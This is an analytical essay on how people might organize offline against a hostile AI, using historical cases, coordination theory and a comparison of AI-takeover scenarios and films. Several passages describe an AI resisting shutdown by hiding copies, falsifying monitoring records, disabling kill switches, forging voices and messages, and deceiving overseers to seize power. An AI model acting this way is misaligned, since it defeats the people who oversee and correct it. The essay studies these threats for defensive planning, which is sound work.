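When organizers leave their phones behind and meet where there are no cameras, an AI can learn what they said only if one of them tells it. It would therefore want human informers, as the Stasi did, to report conversations its equipment missed.

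The Stasi's experience suggests that good informers are hard to find. Bernd Florath writes in Münkel's collection that the Stasi seldom used outright blackmail, because informers recruited that way were unreliable. It preferred people who believed in the regime, and about half of its informers belonged to the ruling party. But critics of the regime were careful around known supporters. Fewer than 4,000 informers, about 2 percent of the total, had the job of getting close to suspected enemies.

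Few people are likely to believe in a hostile AI's cause, but it could recruit people without revealing who they were working for. It might pay them through a company, pose as the police, or even pose as the leadership of the resistance and ask members to report on one another for the sake of security. Maria Shults, the niece of General Kutepov, served the Trust for years without knowing that the Soviet police controlled it. Her sincere letter about the Trust helped persuade Reilly to go to Russia.

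The usual protection is to admit only people whom a member has known for years. This works well against AI personas and newly hired strangers, because an AI can't create someone who went to school with a committee member. It fails when the AI recruits the old friend. The East German dissident Vera Wollenberger discovered after 1989 that her husband had informed on her to the Stasi. It can also fail when an honest person vouches for something false, as Shults's letter shows.

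Strict vetting also slows growth and can leave a group with members who all know the same people. Even without recruiting informers, an AI could exploit the fear of them by spreading rumors about the most effective members. The Stasi did something similar when it denounced some of its former informers as Stasi spies. Expelling people because of a rumor would let the AI influence who stays in the group, so it would be safer to give a suspect less sensitive work while somebody checks the facts.

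Florath also writes that many informers in the 1980s got out simply by telling a friend or a pastor what they had been doing. This made them useless to the Stasi, which usually closed their files. A resistance group could encourage such confessions by promising not to punish anyone who comes forward. The promise would help most with people whom the AI had frightened or tricked, and least with those who wanted its money.

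### How to test whether organizers could hide

A realistic experiment would put a real secret group among people who aren't hiding anything. Researchers could recruit several thousand volunteers in one city who agree to share their phone records and let cameras follow them for six months. A few dozen of them would secretly organize a harmless event, using couriers and face-to-face meetings, while an AI tried to identify the organizers.

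The researchers should measure how often the AI detects each contact, how much repeated contact raises that rate, and how many innocent people it wrongly flags for each organizer it identifies. They could repeat the experiment with some organizers paid to inform, to see how much the AI's success depends on informers. If the AI found most of the group from records and cameras alone, with few false alarms, organizers would have little hope of hiding in a heavily monitored city. But small groups of old friends would still have a good chance of staying hidden if the AI succeeded only with informers.

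## Coordinating many people through slow channels

A group of old friends may stay hidden from a hostile AI, but it can't stop the AI alone. A national strike might need a thousand such groups to stop work on the same day, though most of the groups have never met and hear from each other only by courier. Couriers can take days, and some never arrive. Computer scientists have proved that when messages can be lost, no number of messages can make two groups certain that they will act together.

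### Two generals who can't agree

The computer scientist Jim Gray described this difficulty, the coordinated attack problem, in 1978. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley below. The divisions will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. The generals have no plan yet. They can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour to cross and may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will.

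General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn. The message arrives, but A doesn't know that, so A waits for a reply. B's reply also arrives, but B doesn't know that, and B knows that A won't move without it. B therefore waits for A to acknowledge the reply, A then needs to hear that the acknowledgement arrived, and so on without end. The committees in Alton, Barrow and Calder had the same problem when they tried to confirm their strike.

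Halpern and Moses prove that no plan can guarantee a joint attack by showing that the last message in any such plan must be unnecessary. Suppose a plan guarantees a joint attack once five messages have arrived. The general who sent the fifth attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack even if the fifth message is lost, so four messages were enough. The same reasoning removes the fourth message, then the third, until none are left. But with no messages, general B has never heard of the attack, so no such plan can exist. *Common knowledge revisited* concludes that generals who insist on a guarantee will never attack, even if every messenger gets through.

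The generals lack common knowledge, the state in which everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds at most one level of this knowledge.

Halpern and Moses use a puzzle to show how a public announcement differs from a private one. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's mud but not their own. Their father tells them together that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know. He then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both answer "no" the first time. If Alice were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known that he was muddy, so Alice can work out from his "no" that she is muddy too. Bob can do the same, and both answer "yes" the second time. If the father had told each child privately, neither would ever have worked it out, because neither would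 have known that the other had been told.

If a thousand couriers each privately tell a different group that the country is ready to strike, every group hears the news, but none can be sure what the others have heard.

The proof shows that messages that may be lost can't create common knowledge, but people can still agree on a plan before they separate. If two generals agree in person to attack on Thursday, they don't need a messenger. The problem returns if they also agree that either of them may cancel, because a general who sends a cancellation doesn't know whether it arrived.

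Real groups mostly get around the problem by accepting some risk. Suppose Alton decides to strike on Monday whatever happens and sends three couriers to Barrow by different routes, each with a 95 percent chance of arriving. Barrow strikes if any of them arrives. The plan fails only if all three are lost, which happens about once in 8,000 attempts (0.05^3) if the losses are independent. Nobody has to confirm anything, because Barrow knows that Alton will strike and Alton accepts the small risk of striking alone. Even if striking alone were nineteen times as bad as striking together was good, the strike would be worthwhile for Alton as long as the chance of Barrow joining was above 95 percent. The bigger danger is that an informer tells the AI about all three routes.

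### A thousand groups and their couriers

The risk grows when messages pass through several couriers. Suppose a central committee wants 1,000 groups to strike. It sends couriers to ten regions, each region sends couriers to ten districts, and each district sends couriers to ten groups. Each trip takes a day and succeeds 95 percent of the time. A group receives the order only if all three trips succeed, so about 857 groups (1,000 × 0.95^3) have it after three days. Their confirmations take three more trips, so about 735 (1,000 × 0.95^6) reach the committee after six days.

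The committee hears nothing from the other 265 groups and can't tell which of them received the order. About 143 never received it, and the other 122 did, but their confirmations were lost on the way back.

It might try to reassure everyone with a second message saying that enough groups have confirmed. If the groups waited for that message, the strike couldn't begin until the ninth day, and only about 735 groups would have received both messages. Acting on the first order would bring out more people six days sooner.

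Canceling the strike is harder. About 122 of the 857 groups that received the order would miss the cancellation and strike anyway. Sending two couriers separately with each message helps a great deal, but it also gives the AI twice as many trips to detect. The last row of the table assumes that it detects 2 percent of them.

| | One courier per trip | Two couriers per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Journeys needed to send one order | 1,110 | 2,220 |
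| Groups that have the order after three days | 857 | 993 |
| Confirmations back after six days | 735 | 985 |
| Groups that miss a later cancellation and strike anyway | 122 | 7 |
| Journeys that the AI notices | 22 | 44 |

The central committee could instead send a second courier on only the ten routes that start from it, which takes fewer extra journeys. With one courier on each of these routes, there is a 40 percent chance of losing at least one, and each loss cuts off a hundred groups. Ten extra journeys would raise the average number of groups reached from 857 to about 900. Doubling the last thousand couriers would raise the average by the same amount but take a thousand extra journeys. However, the AI can do this calculation too, and would concentrate on finding the couriers who leave the committee.

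### Solidarity without telephones

Poland's Solidarity trade union had nearly 10 million members when the government declared martial law on December 13, 1981. The authorities cut telephone service overnight and detained thousands of activists, including most of the national leaders. Those who escaped went into hiding and kept in touch by courier. Printers in apartments and cellars produced hundreds of underground papers, including *Tygodnik Mazowsze*, which grew to tens of thousands of copies a week. The papers carried news and instructions to people the couriers didn't know.

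The union survived underground, but it was slow. Four regional leaders in hiding took more than four months, until April 22, 1982, to set up a national committee. The committee then called for demonstrations on August 31, the anniversary of the agreement that had allowed the union to exist, and people marched in dozens of towns. A national strike it called for November 10 mostly failed. Many workers were exhausted and afraid of losing their jobs, and the government had time to pressure the likely strikers. Lost messages can't explain the failure, because both workers and police had known the date for weeks.

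Solidarity also had faster channels. Radio Free Europe, an American-funded station in Munich, broadcast the underground's statements across Poland. In the spring of 1982, an underground station in Warsaw asked people to flash their lights if they could hear its broadcast. Lights flashed across the city, showing both the broadcasters and anyone looking out of a window that other people were listening.

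### Why public signals work

The political scientist Michael Chwe has explained why it matters that listeners know about each other. In an example adapted from his *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (2000), four towns, Alton, Barrow, Calder and Denby, lie in a ring. Each is willing to strike, but only if at least three of the four do. Each exchanges couriers with its two neighbors to learn whether they are willing.

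Alton hears that Barrow and Denby are willing, so counting itself, it knows of three willing towns, enough for a strike. But it has heard nothing about Calder, on the far side of the ring. If Calder were unwilling, Barrow would know of only two willing towns, itself and Alton, and would stay at work. The same is true of Denby. Alton therefore can't count on either of them to strike, so it stays at work. The other towns reason the same way, and nobody strikes, although every town knows that enough towns are willing.

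If Alton, Barrow and Calder sent delegates to one meeting, all three would strike, because each would see the others learn the same thing. The meeting connects three pairs of towns and the ring connects four, so making sure people hear the news together is more useful than adding connections.

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), Chwe applies this idea to ceremonies, rallies and broadcasts, whose audiences learn that other people have received the same message. He found that American advertisers of products people like to share, such as beer, paid more per viewer for the most popular television programs. This evidence is indirect, since popular programs may be worth more to advertisers for other reasons.

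Before the Normandy landings, British planners used the BBC to reach French resistance groups at the same time. The BBC's French service regularly read out odd "personal messages", each with a meaning that agents had already agreed with a particular group. On June 1, 1944, it broadcast the opening of a poem by Paul Verlaine, the signal for one network of railway saboteurs to stand by. The next lines, broadcast on the evening of June 5, were the signal to act that night. Similar phrases went to groups across the country. By a widely repeated count, the resistance made 950 of the 1,050 railway cuts planned for that night.

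The broadcast worked quickly because agents had already spent months delivering phrases, explosives and lists of targets, so the radio had to carry only a few words. A group that knew its phrase could also be fairly sure that London had sent the message, unless the Germans had captured the agent who delivered the phrase. German intelligence had learned what the Verlaine lines meant and alerted one army near Calais, but the army in Normandy did not go on full alert.

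The planners called out the whole country to hide where the landings would be, but this also endangered groups hundreds of kilometers from any Allied soldier. On June 10 General Pierre Koenig, who commanded the resistance from London, ordered fighters to curb guerrilla activity. By then thousands had begun to gather openly on the Vercors plateau in southeastern France, where German troops killed hundreds of people in July. An AI that could imitate the broadcaster could deliberately cause the same kind of disaster by calling everyone out too early.

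### Mondays in Leipzig

In Leipzig in 1989, people could join a demonstration without orders because they knew when and where to go. A small congregation had met at St Nicholas' Church every Monday since the early 1980s to pray for peace, and activists built on the habit. Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* puts the crowd there on September 4 at about 1,200. Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, counts demonstrations on thirteen Mondays in a row from September 25, with a peak of more than 300,000 people on November 6. On average, the crowd roughly doubled each week from September 4 to November 6. Opp, Voss and Gern (1995), in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, conclude that no group organized the decisive gathering on October 9.

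*The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann, 1994) studies 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991 and interprets them as an informational cascade, in which each crowd revealed something about the regime that people had kept to themselves. Someone who stayed at home one Monday could see how many others had gone and decide again a week later. Because the time and place were fixed, this required no membership list or courier network.

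A small model in Lohmann's 1997 article shows how much depends on what people expect. Ten people each have a private cost of joining a revolt, drawn at random between 0 and 1. If at least three join, the revolt succeeds and everyone gains 1. Each person joins if their cost is lower than their chance of being the one who tips the result. The same ten people can end up in three different situations, each of which sustains itself:

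- Nobody expects anyone to join, and nobody does.
- Each person has a 3.6 percent chance of joining, and the revolt succeeds about once in 200 attempts.
- Each person has a 28 percent chance of joining, and the revolt succeeds about 57 percent of the time.

Lohmann built this model to criticize another theory, and real crowds are far larger than the one in it. But it suggests that an AI could stop a protest without blocking any messages, by convincing people that nobody else will come. Forged polls or pictures of an empty square could do this. The lie would be harder to keep up in Leipzig itself, where people could walk to the square and look.

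A fixed meeting time lets people coordinate, but it does not protect them from an adversary that is willing to shoot. In Leipzig, the police also knew when to come, and the crowds were safe on October 9 because the authorities decided not to use the forces they had assembled. In June 1953, Soviet tanks had helped crush the East German uprising.

### What happened when governments cut the networks

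Internet shutdowns are only a partial test of the case for offline organizing, because they show what people do when an adversary blocks messages but not when it forges them. The effects of a shutdown are also hard to isolate, because governments usually impose one when they expect trouble or are about to use force.

In the most famous case, Egypt's government cut the internet and mobile phones early on January 28, 2011, after three days of protest. In *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest*, Hassanpour (2017) compares events in Cairo on January 25 and 28 minute by minute, and also uses emails organizers sent beforehand. He argues that the shutdown spread protests from the area around Tahrir Square to the whole city. By six in the evening on January 28, protesters had overwhelmed the police, and the government called in the army.

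His explanation, described in Slee's (2011) review of an earlier version, is that people take their cue from those they are in touch with. Suppose a man will protest if at least half of his contacts do. With a phone he has ten contacts, and two are protesting, so he stays home. Without it he is in touch with only three neighbors, and if two of them are protesting, he goes out. Losing contact with cautious friends can therefore make people bolder. Slee found the argument valuable but wasn't convinced, because the events in Cairo allow other interpretations.

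*The 'Kill Switch' as 'Suicide Switch'* (Gerbaudo, 2013) draws on interviews with 15 middle-class activists. Gerbaudo reports that the crowd in central Cairo grew from between 20,000 and 50,000 on January 25 to more than 200,000 on January 28. In his view, the shutdown angered previously passive young people and forced sympathizers into the streets because they could no longer follow events from home. But he also found that some activists had expected the shutdown, collected email addresses and announced meeting points well in advance. January 28 was also a Friday, when large crowds gather at mosques, and organizers had already called for a "Friday of Anger". The day may have succeeded for the same reason as Leipzig's Mondays, with the shutdown making little difference. The activists also gave their interviews after they had won, so their accounts may reflect the kind of hindsight Lohmann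 warned about in surveys of Leipzig's demonstrators.

Syria provides the best evidence that shutdowns can help the side that imposes them. *Pulling the plug* (Gohdes, 2015) compared daily documented killings by the government with nationwide internet outages between March 2011 and September 2013. The government killed significantly more people around the outages, especially where it was fighting armed groups. Gohdes found no sign that it used the outages to hide deaths. When she shifted the outage dates by up to 30 days in either direction as a check, the pattern disappeared. In an interview with EFF, a digital rights group, she said that killings rose just before and during the outages but not afterward, which counts against the idea that the shutdowns provoked protests that the army then suppressed.

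Gohdes argues that the government wanted to disrupt rebels who planned attacks and shared information online. Her data fit that argument, but they measure killings rather than how well the rebels coordinated. A crowd that knows where to meet can also do without the constant updates that armed groups need in a moving battle.

African governments imposed 28 shutdowns in 2024, twice as many as in 2016, according to Context's *Q&A*. In *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness*, Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo (2020) looked at daily counts of peaceful demonstrations and riots before, during and after shutdowns between 2017 and mid-2019. They found no strong, immediate effect in either direction. Where people had been protesting steadily, the protests usually continued or surged when the shutdown began. They chose cases in which protests were already under way, and they say they weren't testing for a statistical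 link.

Their most detailed case is Sudan, where the government blocked social media for 68 days during the uprising against President Omar al-Bashir. People protested on 95 of the uprising's 113 days, and three of the four largest surges came during the block. An alliance of 17 professional unions coordinated some of the protests. The capital's share of protests rose from 11 percent in December 2018 to 30.5 percent in March 2019, whereas Hassanpour's theory would predict that protests would spread out. But the block was partial, some people used software to get around it, and only about 28 percent of Sudanese used the internet.

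Iran's shutdown of January 2026 was much closer to total. On January 8, the government cut foreign connections, the domestic network, mobile phones and even landlines, according to Filterwatch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026). *Iran's latest internet blackout extends to phones and Starlink* (2026), by researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, dates the protests from December 30 to January 13, which means they ended within a week of the cut. Security forces were violently suppressing the protests at the same time, so the protests might have ended as quickly without the shutdown.

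Research on Iran's 2026 shutdowns has concentrated on the network. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reconstructs the timeline and the ways people got around the restrictions, mostly from public measurements. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) also covers a second shutdown, which began on March 1 and lasted 86 days. During both, 80 to 88 percent of Iran's blocks of internet addresses still appeared in the routing announcements that networks exchange, while equipment inside the country discarded the traffic. Anyone monitoring only the announcements would have thought most of the network was working. After the government restored access, about 3 million devices seemed to come online, but most were false replies from equipment at Iran's border. A hostile AI could use similar methods to hide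 a shutdown from people abroad who might otherwise help.

### Motorcycle messengers in a war game

In the summer of 2002 the American military ran Millennium Challenge, a war game that combined live exercises with computer simulation. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the weaker side, which resembled a Persian Gulf state. The American side expected to knock out his communications or listen to them, but he sent orders by motorcycle messenger, hid signals in the call to prayer and launched aircraft without radios. He then attacked first with missiles and small boats, and sank 16 American ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier.

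The organizers refloated the ships, restricted what Van Riper could do, and restarted the exercise. He stepped down as commander in protest. Many people have since cited the exercise as proof that simple communications can defeat advanced technology.

Critics often complain that the simulation favored him by letting his messengers deliver orders instantly, as though by radio, and giving the American side no chance to intercept them. Public accounts document this less well than the restart, but it would be a serious flaw, because couriers' main weaknesses are delay and capture. Other critics point out that peacetime shipping rules had forced the fleet to sit unusually close to shore and that the simulation didn't represent its defenses properly. The exercise is therefore poor evidence that couriers can keep up with a fast enemy, though it is better evidence that a commander who has distributed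 a plan beforehand needs very few messages on the day.

### Cutting the power to an AI

A strike can succeed even if 143 of 1,000 groups never hear about it, but some tasks fail if a single participant is missing. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, Brown University, October 28, 2026) gives the example of cutting the electricity to an AI that has escaped its operator's control. It concludes that American officials could not legally do so quickly.

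The paper describes a ladder of six responses:

1. The developer or operator detects what the AI is doing.
2. They disconnect it or cancel its passwords.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data center's operator shuts down the building.
5. The authorities force network companies to disconnect it.
6. The utility or the government cuts the electricity.

Each step can fail. The AI may have passwords nobody knows about, or copies on computers the developer doesn't control. Cutting the electricity may not work either, because in two recent cases data centers that lost their grid connection kept running on backup generators.

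Disconnecting the network depends most on coordination. Officials would have to reach many private companies, and a single connection left open could be enough for the AI. If ten companies each had a 95 percent chance of receiving the order and obeying it in time, the chance that all ten did so would be 60 percent. With thirty companies, it would fall to 21 percent, even though couriers with the same 95 percent success rate were good enough for a strike.

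Colgan and colleagues add that people might not agree quickly enough that the AI was out of control, and that a capable AI would try to cause that disagreement. It could falsify its monitoring records or persuade the people who would give the order to pull the plug. Their paper covers only American authorities and AIs running on hardware that someone can identify. They acknowledge that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if the AI can move elsewhere before officials detect it and issue an order.

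AI companies are trying to remove people from this process. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic switch doesn't have to wait for ten companies to agree. But it is software, so a hostile AI might disable it before it is needed.

### Days against minutes

The central committee needed nine days to send an order, collect confirmations and tell everyone to go ahead. An AI that reconsidered its plans every ten minutes could change them about 1,300 times in that period. It could offer higher pay in one region, arrest leaders in another and move supplies out of the places it expected to lose. The groups would still be carrying out an order written for the previous week's situation.

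The delay also makes it hard to keep the date secret. If each of the 857 groups had a 1 in 500 chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one did would be 82 percent. Organizers should therefore choose a large action that can work even if its opponent knows the date, as Leipzig's demonstrations did. If they can't, they should withhold the date until a public signal can reach everyone at once.

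Speed helps the AI most when the contest takes place on computers. The model that Air and colleagues tested spread through four countries in less than three hours, before the committee's first couriers would have reached the regions. No courier network could organize a response that quickly. Only people who were already next to the machines and already had instructions could act in time.

Thinking quickly gives the AI less of an advantage against a strike. As long as it depends on people for physical work such as mining copper, it has to send police or soldiers to force strikers back to work, and they travel little faster than couriers on motorcycles. A month-long strike also doesn't need everyone to start in the same hour, so groups that hear about it three days late can still join.

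Slow channels are good enough to prepare people, spread a plan and sustain a long refusal to cooperate, but much too slow to manage a battle. A fixed date is a safer way to start an action than a broadcast because it gives the AI no signal to block or forge, but the date can't reflect anything that happens after people agree on it.

### Evidence that is still missing

Most studies of shutdowns can't separate the effects of losing communication from the effects of the government's decision to use force. Accidental outages would be better evidence. Researchers could compare places where a damaged cable or a lightning strike cut the internet during a wave of protests with similar places that stayed connected. Syria's outage of November 2012 may be one such case. Edward Snowden, who leaked National Security Agency documents, said the agency caused it accidentally during a failed hacking attempt.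 One outage proves little, but a few dozen could show whether protests shrink when people lose internet access for reasons unrelated to the protests.

Accidental outages wouldn't show how people cope with an adversary that reacts, so researchers could ask a few hundred volunteer groups in different towns to carry out a harmless task together, such as hanging a blue cloth from a window on the same evening. Some groups would use only couriers, some would use couriers and a radio signal, and some would follow a date fixed in advance. An AI would try to disrupt them with forged messages and false reports about what the other groups were doing. Halfway through, the organizers would try to cancel the task, and the number of cloths that still appeared would show how much control the organizers had kept.

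A new version of Millennium Challenge could test the military case. The referees would make every courier spend real time on the road, and an AI commanding the other side could try to catch them. If the courier side won only when it attacked first, careful preparation could make up for slow messages at the start of a conflict but not for long afterward.

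## Which takeover stories assume that offline channels work

Many people first encounter the idea of an AI takeover in a film, a novel or a researcher's scenario. Writers usually don't argue for their choice of whether the characters can communicate without the AI's help. They may simply assume that a radio in a bunker works, or that nobody thinks of using one.

Five of the ten stories compared here come from people who study AI risk. Gwern, in *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), imagines an AI nicknamed Clippy that escapes from a company's experiment and destroys humanity within about a month. The race ending of *AI 2027* takes until 2030. Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) is about an AI called U3, which tricks the United States and China into a war, releases engineered diseases and keeps a few people alive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate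 Soares devote a third of their 2025 book to an AI called Sable, whose story the study guide SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells chapter by chapter. The most recent, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), changes *AI 2027* by giving the leading company two strong rivals. (AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* isn't on the list because it recommends what governments should do and doesn't predict a takeover.)

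The other five are the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the *Terminator* films (from 1984), the television series *Battlestar Galactica* (2003–2009), the film *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023) and Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966).

| Story | Does the AI hold the networks? | Do people have another channel? | How do they know a message is genuine? | Does the AI attack the channel? | Would the plot fail without it? |
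|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern | It controls about a billion devices | None shown | Often they don't | There is none to attack | No |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | It runs its maker's cybersecurity and advises the government | Nobody looks for one | The question never comes up | It has no need to | No |
| Clymer | Partly, by hacking | None that affects the plot | They fail to spot the deception | It has no need to | No |
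| Sable | It hacks widely but can't enter isolated military labs | The labs' closed networks, which nobody uses to resist | The question never comes up | It gets around them with a plague | No |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Partly; it has hacked military software in many countries | Diplomacy and inspectors on site | Inspectors look for themselves | No, though it spreads propaganda | Yes |
| *Colossus* | Yes, and it watches its creator by camera | A private bedroom and a meeting abroad | They talk face to face | It has one participant killed | The plan against it would, but that fails anyway |
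| *Terminator* | Yes | Radio and meetings | Voices, trick questions and guard dogs | Yes, with imitated voices, infiltrators and a false signal | Yes |
| *Battlestar Galactica* | Enough to disable most warships | Radio, and corded phones on an old ship | Familiar faces, later a slow blood test | Yes, with infiltrators and a virus | Yes |
| *Dead Reckoning* | Almost anything digital | Paper and meetings | By voice, until the AI imitates one | It forges the team's radio traffic but can't alter the paper | Probably |
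| Heinlein | Yes, and it sides with the rebels | Small cells that can meet | They trust the computer | No | No, because the rebels rely on the phones |

### Stories in which nobody resists

Only one of the five expert scenarios would turn out differently without offline channels. In the other four, hardly anyone organizes against the AI, so the writers don't have to decide whether those channels would work.

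In *AI 2027*, people communicate freely before the story's most important decision. In October 2027, a whistleblower gives *The New York Times* a memo warning that Agent-4, the leading company's model, may be working against its makers. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Worried researchers then make their case to a committee of company and government representatives, which votes 6–4 to keep using the model. The committee hears the warning, which the AI has not blocked or forged, but is more afraid of losing to China.

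Two months later, Agent-4's successor considers an open coup but decides against it because people could probably still "pull the plug". It makes itself useful instead. Officials talk to it for hours a day, and by 2029 most people wouldn't resist, even though they know the AIs could overpower them. A secret courier network would therefore carry few messages. When the AI kills almost everyone, the survivors include sailors on submarines, who presumably have radios, but the scenario covers their fate in only half a sentence.

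According to SuperSummary, Sable escapes from its maker, Galvanic, and secretly replaces the company's next product, Sable-mini, with a version that serves its own plans. It can then keep a file on every person on Earth. But it can't get into some military AI labs because their networks are air-gapped, with no connection to the outside, and it fears that one of these labs will build a rival.

Because the air gap works, Sable arranges a pandemic to attack the people the gap was supposed to protect. The virus gives people up to 12 kinds of cancer about a month after what seems to be a cold, and within six months a tenth of humanity is dead. AI researchers die in especially large numbers because many had attended a conference in San Francisco as the virus began to spread.

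Each patient also needs a personal cure, which takes Sable-mini an hour to design, so the world runs Sable-mini on every graphics processor it has. If somebody worked out the truth and sent it to every town by bicycle, the towns would still have to decide whether to shut down the only thing keeping their sick alive, and having offline channels wouldn't make it any easier to persuade them.

Gwern's story comes closer to showing a fight over communication. Clippy uses a single flaw in the Linux operating system to take over about a billion devices. When security researchers start to investigate, it writes inflammatory posts in their names and style. Their employers fire them, and their protests that somebody hacked their accounts sound like excuses. Clippy also confuses the associates of presidents and other important people by using "doppelgangers", models trained on everything each person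 has ever said online.

Even so, a genuine warning gets through. A secret AI at a national laboratory notices what is happening and tells its overseers to press the emergency button. The managers who read the message lack the authority to press it but can check for a false alarm, so they rerun the whole analysis, and Clippy destroys the building with hijacked drones before they finish. London made the opposite mistake when it trusted its captured agents' messages for two years despite their missing security checks. Neither London nor the managers had a rule that obliged them to act on the warning they received.

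People, not Clippy, finally shut down the internet. Analysts take apart the software on one infected device on a Wednesday, and on Thursday the better-organized parts of the internet carry out old emergency plans. This causes an immediate global recession and takes law-abiding companies offline, while satellites, microwave links and forgotten cables keep Clippy connected. Gwern doesn't show anyone switching to radio or couriers, and they would have had very little time to do so. The central committee with a thousand groups needed three days to deliver one order. At that speed, an order sent on Wednesday would have arrived on Saturday, but a much more capable successor to Clippy is running by Thursday.

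Clymer's U3 sets two well-organized militaries against each other. People can coordinate very well and still fight the wrong enemy, as these militaries do and as the officials in RAND's exercises nearly did when they suspected China.

### Governments that keep talking

The 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project is the exception among the five. Its version of Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies with China's leading AI. After the American president orders it shut down, it releases its weights online and offers its services to leaders in several dozen countries. More than a dozen countries start using it, and it gains control of drones and missiles, partly with permission and partly by hacking. Yet the two AIs put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent, and much of that chance depends on turning people against one another.

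In this story, Iranian drones hit a data center in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn of a nuclear response if American AI keeps advancing. The United States answers with limited force, and the governments negotiate a treaty that almost works. For the first few months they enforce it by hand. They shut down roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, which makes training a new model impossible. Inspectors from several countries stay at the sites. Cutting the cables makes the treaty easier to verify, because inspectors can see the cuts themselves without trusting a message from anyone.

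The diplomacy before that point is much less secure. Agent-4 is the best hacker in the story, has hidden back doors in military software and aims to start a war. A forged threat from Washington to Moscow, or a real reassurance delayed by an hour, might have started one. The scenario includes neither, and presidents' messages reach other presidents unchanged, without explanation.

The treaty isn't much of a victory for people either. The AIs recommend it, and it conceals a deal between them that leaves three-quarters of outer space to the two hostile ones. So the governments' channels may survive partly because a negotiated settlement suits the AIs. Daniel Kokotajlo comments that the sequence seems "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he has seen similar turns in the exercises his group runs.

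### Forged voices and false signals

Fiction deals far more with whether a message is genuine. In the first *Terminator* film, the machine sent to kill Sarah Connor answers the phone in her mother's voice, and Sarah tells it where she is staying. In the second film, from 1991, a friendly machine uses the same trick to test who answers the phone at John Connor's foster home. Speaking in John's voice, it asks what is wrong with Wolfie. A voice like the foster mother's replies that Wolfie is fine. The family's dog is called Max, so the speaker must be an impostor.

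A question with a false assumption in it is a good test of identity. Someone who is only guessing will agree with the assumption, and an eavesdropper who doesn't know it is false learns nothing from the answer. But like a test of shared memories, it fails against an AI that has read the family's emails.

The resistance in these films also keeps dogs at the doors of its shelters because dogs can smell the machines that look like people, though they can't detect a human informer.

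*Terminator Salvation* (2009) contains the most elaborate deception. Skynet, the hostile AI, plants a radio signal that seems to switch off its machines. The resistance discovers the signal, and its commanders plan a general attack around it. John Connor's test appears to succeed, but Skynet follows the signal to the commanders' submarine and kills them. As with the Soviet Trust, a trial run couldn't expose the trick, because Skynet could decide which trials to let the resistance win. The commanders might have survived if they hadn't all been in one place with the transmitter.

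In *Dead Reckoning*, an AI called the Entity can alter almost any digital record, so intelligence agencies fill a room with typists who copy their files onto paper. That protects the files from later changes, much as the newspaper fingerprints did in the Australian voting system, but a typist who copies an already altered record preserves the forgery. Paper also can't protect a live conversation. In Venice, the hero follows directions through his earpiece from a colleague, Benji, until he realizes that the Entity is imitating Benji's voice. By then it has led him away from a friend who needs him, and she dies. The team has no code word, even though they are professionals who know that the Entity can imitate people.

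The sequel, *The Final Reckoning* (2025), does better. The president sends the hero to an admiral with a handwritten date that has a private meaning for the two women. The hero acts as a courier for this pre-shared secret, and the admiral accepts it.

*Battlestar Galactica* begins with an attack by the Cylons, intelligent machines that people built as servants. The Cylons disable the human fleet through a back door in its navigation software. The warship Galactica escapes because its commander, William Adama, has always refused to network its computers. Its crew also use corded phones. Vitalik Buterin objects to this picture of defense, but the series also shows its limits. In a later episode, the crew have to link their computers for a few minutes to make an urgent calculation, and a Cylon virus gets in.

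The Cylons also use infiltration, and keeping a ship off networks does not protect it from that. Some Cylons look exactly human, and one who believes she is a loyal officer shoots Adama. The scientist Gaius Baltar develops a blood test to detect them, but each sample takes eleven hours. At that rate, testing the roughly 48,000 survivors one after another would take about 60 years.

### A secret conversation that isn't enough

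*Colossus* has perhaps the best offline channel of the ten. Colossus, an American defense computer, joins forces with its Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and holds the world hostage with nuclear missiles. It watches its creator, Charles Forbin, day and night. Forbin persuades it that he needs privacy with a mistress, a colleague plays the part, and the two exchange messages in bed. The channel uses no equipment that Colossus could hack, the supposed affair gives them a believable reason to meet, and each can see who the other is.

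Forbin and his colleagues still lose. They plan for technicians to disable the missiles secretly during routine maintenance, but Colossus, which never overheard the plan, notices the tampering and detonates missiles in their silos. Earlier in the film, Forbin also meets Guardian's designer face to face in Rome, and the computers force the Soviet government to have him killed. An AI that can't hear a conversation can still detect what people do as a result of it. This matters less for a strike, which is meant to be visible once it begins, than for Forbin's plan, which had to stay secret for as long as the technicians were working.

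In Heinlein's novel, the computer that runs the Moon's phones, nicknamed Mike, befriends a repairman and helps the colonists rebel against the authority that governs them from Earth. Mike puts their initial chance of success at about one in seven. The rebels organize in cells of three, but Mike can connect any member to the leadership without either learning who the other is. This gives them both the safety of cells and the speed of a central switchboard, a combination that Lindelauf and colleagues' model doesn't allow.

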